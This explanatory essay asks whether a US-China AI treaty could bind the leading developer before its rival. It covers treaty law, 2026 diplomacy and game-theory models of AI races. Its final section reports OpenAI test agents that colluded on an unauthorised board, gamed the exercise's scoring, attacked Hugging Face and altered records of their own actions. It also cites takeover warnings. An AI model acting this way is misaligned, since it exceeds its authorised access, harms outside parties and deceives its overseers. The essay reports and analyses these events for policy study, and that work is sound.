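# Could an AI treaty bind the leading developers before their rivals accept equal obligations?

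## What would a binding AI treaty be, and what exists today?

A binding AI treaty would be a written agreement between states, under international law, that obliges each of them to control how developers on its territory build, test, secure or release the most capable AI systems. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for such a treaty, have not made one. The United States is the leader because its developers have the most capable systems. China is the chief rival, close enough behind to overtake if American developers slow down. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

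People who want a treaty worry about misuse, such as cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. They also worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Precautions take time and money, so a frontier developer (a company or state project that builds the most capable general AI models) may lose ground if it takes them alone. Governments face the same problem with each other. This is why people dispute whether the leader would accept binding limits before its rival accepts equivalent ones.

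### How a treaty reaches a company

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A "protocol", an "accord" or an exchange of letters can qualify if the states meant to bind themselves. States usually do so in two steps. First a representative signs, which obliges the state only to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Then the state ratifies, giving its final consent after whatever approval its constitution requires. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force, and from then on a party cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. No world police force enforces treaties, so if one party cheats, the others have to respond themselves by protesting, retaliating or suspending their own obligations.

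The parties to an AI treaty would be states, not companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, so each state would have to turn its promise into rules for the companies under its jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a good model. Each party must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state to do. Private chemical plants file declarations with their governments and admit international inspectors. An AI treaty would similarly need each state to have a law that empowers an agency to demand reports or tests from developers and penalise those who refuse.

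The United States has no federal law requiring developers to test new models. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. A treaty with compulsory tests would therefore require new American law before it could bind companies there. China, by contrast, has since 2023 required security assessments and registration for many generative AI services that companies offer to the public, though regulators wrote those rules largely with content in mind.

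### Declarations and pledges

The signatories of a political declaration do not intend to bind themselves in law, even though the document can look like a treaty and carry the same leaders' names. A state that breaks one loses some trust and goodwill but incurs no legal responsibility. The best-known example in AI is the Bletchley Declaration, agreed at a summit in England in November 2023 by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study the risks together, but none of them accepted any limits.

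Company pledges are weaker still, since a company can usually rewrite its own promise. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to define levels of risk beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. One of them, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Government testing in the United States is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before deployment.

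States have broken binding treaties, and they have kept some non-binding declarations for decades. But a leader that relies on a declaration and slows down has no legal claim against a rival that then speeds up, which is why so much of the argument concerns binding obligations.

### What a treaty could require

The lightest proposed duty is incident reporting. A government would tell the others when an AI system under its jurisdiction did something dangerous, such as breaking into an outside computer network during a test. Reporting takes almost no development time, though it may expose facts that a government or company would rather keep secret. Testing is somewhat more demanding. Developers would have to check a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and perhaps before using it internally. The treaty would also have to specify what happens when a model fails.

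A duty to secure models would require developers to protect their weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, from theft. The leader has reason to do this even without a treaty, because it has the most to lose from theft and good security protects its lead, meaning the number of months the rival needs to reach the leader's present capability.

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without halting development. Negotiators could set a ceiling on the computing power used in a single training run and raise it on a schedule. Or they could restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A halt would go further and stop training above some level until the parties agreed on terms for resuming. Pacing and halts directly reduce the leader's lead if the rival carries on, so who goes first matters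 most for these measures. A government that refuses to halt alone might still, without contradiction, agree to report incidents alone.

### What would make obligations equivalent

Obligations are equivalent when they restrain two parties to a comparable degree. People mean at least three things by this: that both parties follow the same rule, bear the same burden, or end up posing the same risk. When one party is ahead, obligations that are equal in one of these senses can be very unequal in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader can carry out a training run using 100 units of computing power and the rival can carry out one using 20.

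| Meaning of "equivalent" | Leader's largest run | Rival's largest run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Same rule: nobody exceeds 30 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Same cost: each gives up half | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Same risk: ceilings of 60 and 15, set by the quality of each side's safeguards | 60 | 15 | 4 to 1 |

The common ceiling is simple and probably the easiest to defend in public, but the leader gives up 70 units while the rival gives up nothing until it grows. The rival would dislike equal proportional cuts because they preserve the leader's advantage, so by agreeing to them it would give up its chance to catch up. Aiming at equal risk comes closest to the purpose of a safety treaty, since what matters to everyone else is how dangerous each side's systems are. But it also gives enormous influence to whoever judges the safeguards. In the example, the ceilings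 would have moved the other way if the assessors had found the leader's safeguards worse instead of the rival's.

Official statements leave this open. China wants relations with the United States to rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of "balance and reciprocity", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both phrases describe the whole relationship, including trade, and a negotiator could not infer from either which row of the table to aim for.

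### The Council of Europe convention

States have drafted one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title adds human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, joined the negotiations, but China did not. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day.

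Parties to the convention commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must have procedures for assessing risks and must give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. These duties are legally binding, but they cover very little of what a frontier developer does. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The same exemption in a treaty meant to slow or supervise the building of powerful models would exclude most of the work the treaty was meant to govern.

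The convention's full obligations cover public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, but it can either apply the same obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Two parties could therefore both comply while placing very different burdens on their developers.

The convention enters into force after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It was still short of that number at the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. The United States, the leader in AI, signed under President Joe Biden but has not ratified. Even if every signatory ratified it, the convention would not bind China, the chief US rival, and would not limit anyone's AI capabilities.

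### Summits and the United Nations

The summits that began at Bletchley Park continued in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and in New Delhi a year later. They have produced declarations and company commitments, but no treaty. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had a working lunch with AI executives at Évian in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the group's reporting framework for AI developers, which ministers had updated a month earlier.

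The United Nations has the widest membership. Its General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 member states were invited, along with companies, researchers and civil society. In about 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Any treaty drafter would have to address this split. The United States took part at working level. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

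The UN also has the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which produced the estimate of computing shares. Its 40 members presented a first report in Geneva. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The UN now has a forum and a source of shared facts, but neither can impose a duty on a state.

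The United States and China have each gathered partners. The American-led Pax Silica initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths rests on a nonbinding declaration with 24 signatories. In Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Tanner and colleagues think it reflects a Chinese ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. Because it has a founding agreement, the organisation could in principle host binding rules later. But cooperation on supply chains and innovation is quite different from limiting what members' own developers may build.

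### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The direct channel between the US and Chinese governments is newer and narrower, and it involves the states whose consent matters most. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May and agreed to start talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned meeting the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The meeting took place during a round of trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the existing economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This setting may matter, since the Treasury has led the American side and AI is being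 discussed alongside tariffs.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own account of it. The White House released the American account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. According to the passage quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange was to take place by November 2026, and the two countries would also open a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not refer here to a future system beyond human ability.

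The Chinese text, which Xinhua carried a day later, matches it closely. The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and on "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is small and perhaps only a matter of taste, but it shows a problem with parallel announcements, which don't give both parties one agreed text to argue from, as a treaty would.

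The September agreement falls short of even the lightest duty a treaty could impose. The governments agreed to build a channel but did not publicly define what must go through it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what notice each side would give the other. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital network, neither published text would oblige Washington to call Beijing. The militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts cited by CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* nonetheless thought the summit's working groups worth having because they could keep disputes from escalating.

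The two governments also disagree on what their talks should lead to. Within days of the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

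On November 10, Bessent gave some details of the American plan. He said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release, how to keep human judgment in command, and the direct line for serious incidents. He also said the two presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, the legal limits on selling or renting advanced AI chips to China, and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power.

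Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent announced that they had reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first statement is much broader than the second. A drone that picks its own target would breach a rule covering any military decision, but might not breach one covering only major operations.

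China's account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions or describe the remark as an agreement, so the public evidence for the understanding comes from only one side. The understanding is still plausible, because Xi and Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding would extend that idea. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Because it concerns how armies use AI, a developer in either country could comply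 fully while training the most powerful model it could afford.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention one. Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open.

Presidents Trump and Xi will next have a chance to meet at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump says Xi will come, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the summit's themes, under innovation. But the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Reuters expected the two presidents to take up unfinished business there on tariff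 cuts and the future of their trade truce.

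## Would an unconstrained race leave every party worse off?

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on little more than talking. Stopping there makes sense if each expects to gain from an AI race, but it is a serious mistake if a race would be worse for both than mutual restraint. Which of these is true depends partly on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, and also on how much each side values victory, how bad it thinks defeat would be and how likely it thinks it is to win. Two governments could therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to race. They could also end up racing even if they agreed that the race was bad for both of them.

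Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish these situations. Below, "restrain" means to accept and keep limits on AI development, and "race" means to develop AI as fast as possible, with only the precautions that competition allows.

### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing brings victory if the rival holds back and avoids defeat if the rival races too. So both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its own. A treaty has to change the payoffs, usually by making cheats likely to be caught and punished.

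In an assurance game, each side prefers to restrain itself as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. It is also called the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each run off after a hare. One side may still race as a precaution if it doubts the other, so a treaty can work just by giving each side enough confidence in what the other is doing.

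In deadlock, both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint, even if they trust each other perfectly, so neither would gain from a treaty. Outsiders may find deadlock hard to tell from distrust, since a government that wants to race has good reason to blame its rival's unreliability.

### A worked example

For illustration, suppose a government scores prevailing over its rival at 100, a stable balance between the two at 50, domination by the rival at 10 and catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if both sides show restraint and 30% if both race.

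Mutual restraint is then worth 95% of 50, or 47.5. In a race with even odds, the average value of winning and losing is 55. The race has a 70% chance of reaching either outcome, so it is worth 38.5, and each side prefers restraint.

But suppose one side holds back while the other races alone and is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 30%, the lone racer's position is worth 70 and the other side's is worth 7. Both sides can see this, so both race. Keeping the deal is worth 47.5, so racing alone stops being the better choice only when the lone racer thinks its risk of catastrophe is above 52.5%, which leaves it less than a 47.5% chance of getting 100.

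The table varies only the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. For simplicity, it assumes this chance is the same whether one side races or both do.

| Catastrophe risk from racing | Both restrain | Both race | Race alone | Restrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 49.5 | 90 | 9 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 47.5 | 38.5 | 70 | 7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 47.5 | 22 | 40 | 4 | Assurance game |

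Deadlock gives way to the prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 14%, and the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game at 52.5%. Because the middle band is so wide, frightening both governments may not be enough. A government that comes to believe the risk is 40% will want a treaty more than before, but it will still gain by cheating on one. The band may be wider in practice, since a lone racer has nobody close behind it and can take more precautions. If a mutual race carried a 60% risk but a lone racer faced only 40%, cheating would be worth 60 and governments would again be tempted to cheat.

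The incentive to cheat depends on the stakes as well as the risk. If AI superiority were less decisive, so that prevailing counted for 70 and losing for 40, a lone racer would lose its reason to cheat at a risk of 32%. Experts disagree about how decisive it would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear a superhuman AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and others think espionage would soon erase any advantage. Anyone who agrees with Fearon has a reason to expect easier cooperation, whatever they think about loss of control.

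### When one side is ahead

The United States is ahead in the race, and a leader has more to give up. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Without catastrophe, the race is worth 82 to it, compared with 55 in an even race. It would accept an equal deal, worth 47.5, only if it put the race's catastrophe risk above about 42%. A deal that preserved its lead would be easier to accept. Suppose that deal is worth 65 to the leader and 35 to the rival without catastrophe, and carries the same 5% risk of catastrophe as the equal deal. The leader would then agree if it put the race's risk above about 25%.

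Whether the rival would take a deal depends on how it rates its own chances of winning. If it accepted that it had only a 20% chance, the race would be worth at most 28 to it, and it would take either deal at any level of risk. But it may well believe the odds are even, perhaps because it trusts its engineers or expects to catch up by copying.

| | Accepts the equal deal if race risk exceeds | Accepts the lead-preserving deal if race risk exceeds |
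|---|---|---|
| Leader, sees its odds as 80% | 42% | 25% |
| Rival, sees its odds as 50% | 14% | 40% |
| Rival, sees its odds as 20% | any risk | any risk |

Suppose both sides put the risk at 30%, but the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the rival thinks the odds are even. They would race towards a result that neither likes much, because the leader would refuse the equal deal in the table and the rival would refuse the other. A compromise would narrowly fail too, since the leader needs at least 57.4 and the rival 38.5, a total of 95.9, and any split of this kind offers only 95. A split becomes workable once both put the risk above about 31%. If they agreed that the odds were 80 to 20, that threshold would fall to about 14%.

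So all parties could think the race dangerous and still fail to agree on a treaty. In this example, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 130%, so at least one estimate must be too high. Evidence about who is really ahead, or about theft, could therefore help a negotiation as much as evidence about catastrophe. If a leader discovered that its rival was stealing its methods and lowered its estimate of its own chances to 60%, it would accept the equal deal at a 26% risk of catastrophe.

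A deal that preserves the leader's advantage suits the leader but gives the rival more reason to break it. The rival gets a payoff of 33.25 by keeping this deal, so it would prefer to race alone for victory at any risk below about 67%, provided it could overtake the leader before anyone noticed. Detection and penalties would have to offset that incentive.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds much the same split between leader and rival. In its model, two states each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper works out how bad that catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe victory, before a state prefers to pause. In a winner-takes-all race where skill counts for much more than luck and the leader has an 80% chance of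 winning, by the paper's formulas the leader would join a mutual pause even if catastrophe were only about 4% as bad as victory is good, while the rival would join only if it were more than three times as bad.

The leader is so willing to pause in this model because it would still be likely to win later and therefore gives up almost nothing. Under the equal deal in the worked example, it would have to give up the victory itself, which is why the same leader looks stubborn there. Roussel and colleagues call the situation in which a cautious leader pauses and a rival races to overtake it "Subversion". They distinguish it from the prisoner's dilemma because only one side has the motive to race.

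Countries with no chance of winning the race would face either domination by the winner or catastrophe. If they value these outcomes as the rival does, they prefer restraint whatever the risk of catastrophe. A close ally of the leader might be less sure, because it might see the leader's victory as partly its own.

### Why racers cut corners

The worked example assumes that a race is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives that danger from competitors' choices. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

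A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The scores of 100 and 10 in the worked example correspond to an enmity of 0.9.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same level of safety, s. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team wins. Teams keep cutting until the gain per unit of safety cut, se/μ, no longer exceeds the expected loss, 1/n. They therefore settle at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this exceeds 1.

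With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, both teams settle on a safety level of one half. Half of these races end in disaster, and each team has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. The race therefore leaves both teams worse off by their own measure, and neither can fix this alone.

In the model, greater enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. More surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities also raises the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 2, the calculated risk is zero when no team knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With five teams, these figures rise to 60%, 67% and 67%.

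When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it still has to lower its safety until undercutting it is no longer worthwhile for the second team. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.9, it settles at a safety level of one third. Pressure from the second team doesn't change who wins, but it makes the win more dangerous. This is perhaps the clearest reason for a leader to want a treaty that slows both sides equally.

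The model is deliberately simple. Teams cannot negotiate, and they race only once. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They also assume that the team with the higher score always wins, although research involves a good deal of luck.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model of a race between two states. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but not certain to. How much more likely depends on the race's decisiveness. In a highly decisive race, a tiny advantage nearly guarantees victory, while in an indecisive one the weaker state can easily win by luck. High decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a state gains a larger chance of winning for each bit of safety it gives up.

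Luck also changes the finding about information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, in which case the laggard sees little point in taking risks and the leader has room to be careful. Or they may find that they are nearly level and cut safety to get ahead. In a highly decisive race with high enmity, the second effect is stronger, and openness is more dangerous than secrecy. At lower decisiveness, openness is safer. For AI, sharing information about capabilities might therefore make the race safer if one side has a comfortable lead and more dangerous if the lead is thin.

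Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with two historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. The Soviets also boasted about their missiles but showed little. The US Air Force privately feared that they would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built fast. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them and because the missile race was largely about numbers, whereas their model is about who gets a new technology first.

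In one extension of the basic model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, as it could if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. This version may fit AI better, since an AI developer can cause an accident with a system it is still testing, whether or not it goes on to win. Both states take fewer precautions in this version than when only the winner's safety counts, because each bears the full loss of performance from its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

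In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A leader facing such a rival has less reason to fear that it will lose the race by being cautious. But this result depends on hostility staying moderate, and the race itself may increase hostility.

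### Temptation or distrust

Models of corner-cutting look like prisoner's dilemmas, in which everyone wants the other side to be careful and nobody wants to go first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is the wrong model for superintelligence. It starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing rely on: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. It argues that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

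They begin with the risk of war. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by sabotage or even a limited attack. The United States could avoid this only in one of three ways. China might fail to grasp what was happening, but that would remove the reason to race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely given the size of the data centres and the amount of electricity they would use. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the contest would be close and leave no time for safety work.

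The greater the military advantage AI is assumed to give, the greater the risk of losing control of it. A system that could overpower every army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped its makers' control. AI would also have to improve very quickly to put one state so far ahead of the others, leaving little time to work out how to control it. If a small group did control such a system, it could overpower its own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

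They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps these last two.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so. This is why they say that checks on compliance could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

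The argument holds only if the combined danger is large, though no single danger has to be huge. In the worked example, cheating stopped benefiting a lone racer once the risk reached 52.5%. Three independent dangers of 25% each would combine to give a 58% risk, which is above that threshold. But one of the three is the concentration of power at home, and the people deciding whether to race might be the ones who gain that power, so they might not count it as a disaster even though their citizens would. Without it, the other two dangers together give a 44% risk, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

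The trust required also depends heavily on the payoffs. At a 60% race risk, the worked example is still an assurance game, but a state should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 71% likely to do so. The threshold is high because racing alone is worth 40, not far below the 47.5 a state gets when both keep the deal, while a state that restrains alone gets almost nothing. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that fear can make trust, rather than temptation, the main obstacle to cooperation, but their claim that little trust would then be enough is less convincing.

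### The case that losing is worse

Many people accept that a race is dangerous and still think that the leader must run it. Their best argument is that if the United States stopped and China continued, Chinese developers could still cause a global catastrophe, and if they didn't, China would dominate. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, making this point. He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies are working to prevent and, if they avoid disaster, to be able to dominate democracies militarily.

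The worked example supports this view of going first. A leader that holds back while its rival races at a 30% risk has a position worth 7. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is better for it unless the risk from a mutual race exceeds 91%. In a similar case from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead, even though this risks everyone's survival.

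This is a strong argument against unilateral restraint but a poor one against a treaty, because mutual restraint becomes more attractive as defeat gets worse. Scoring domination at −50 makes it worse than catastrophe, which corresponds to the enmity above 1 that Armstrong and colleagues left out. A leader with 80% odds of winning still has a one-in-five chance of that outcome, so it would accept the equal deal once the race risk reached 32%, rather than 42%. Fear of defeat also raises the trust that a deal requires, from 71% to 80% in the assurance game with a 60% race risk. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory should therefore want a treaty more than others do, but should also be much harder to satisfy about compliance.

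It also matters how likely the rival is to race if nobody provokes it. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint might raise the 20% in the example above. Roussel and colleagues, however, report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. The institute argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". One company's plan is weak evidence of a national sprint, but a government planning for the worst would find it hard to ignore.

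Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but objects that people who warn of a Chinese lead seldom specify what China would lead in. Higher scores on AI benchmarks don't win wars, but an advantage matters if it is large enough to beat the other side's countermeasures, an army can use it at scale, and it lasts beyond the next release. He also points out that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Beijing to act over Taiwan or against American AI projects while it still can.

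War is one of the three risks in the title of Rendall and colleagues' paper, along with being overtaken and losing control. They add that a race would encourage armies to automate decisions, leaving less time to think in a crisis, and that nobody can count AI capabilities as inspectors count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. The worked example left out war. At a catastrophe risk of 30%, a leader with 80% odds values the race at 57.4 and refuses the equal deal. A one-in-five chance of a ruinous war lowers that value to 45.9, so the leader should take the deal.

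### What changed in 2026

For years, people argued about loss of control over AI mostly from theory and small experiments. In July 2026, AI developers lost control on a larger scale, though the damage was limited. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, another company that hosts AI models and data.

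OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the exercise. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined to find out how the exercise was scored, so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. Some also tried to alter the records of their own actions. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible.

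The investigators found that the agents' actions only rarely seemed intended to deceive humans. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. But hundreds of them worked together and attacked another company, though nobody had told them to do either. Most of the activity came from an internal model, so a treaty that covered only model releases would not have applied to it. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A developer under less pressure might have noticed sooner, though the findings don't show that competition caused the incident.

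METR and Redwood investigated without payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour in connection with the attack. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach, which continued inside OpenAI's own systems after July 13. When the reports came out on August 26, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

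The attack helped to change Amodei's mind. In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors.

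Amodei also points out that the case for restraint depends on the time gained being useful. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The worked example rests on a similar assumption, that restraint cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. If restraint cut it only to 20%, mutual restraint would be worth 40 and the race 38.5, and hardly anyone would negotiate a treaty for so small a difference.

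Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe. In September, he said he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that in a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, delivered a similarly bleak message, according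 to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

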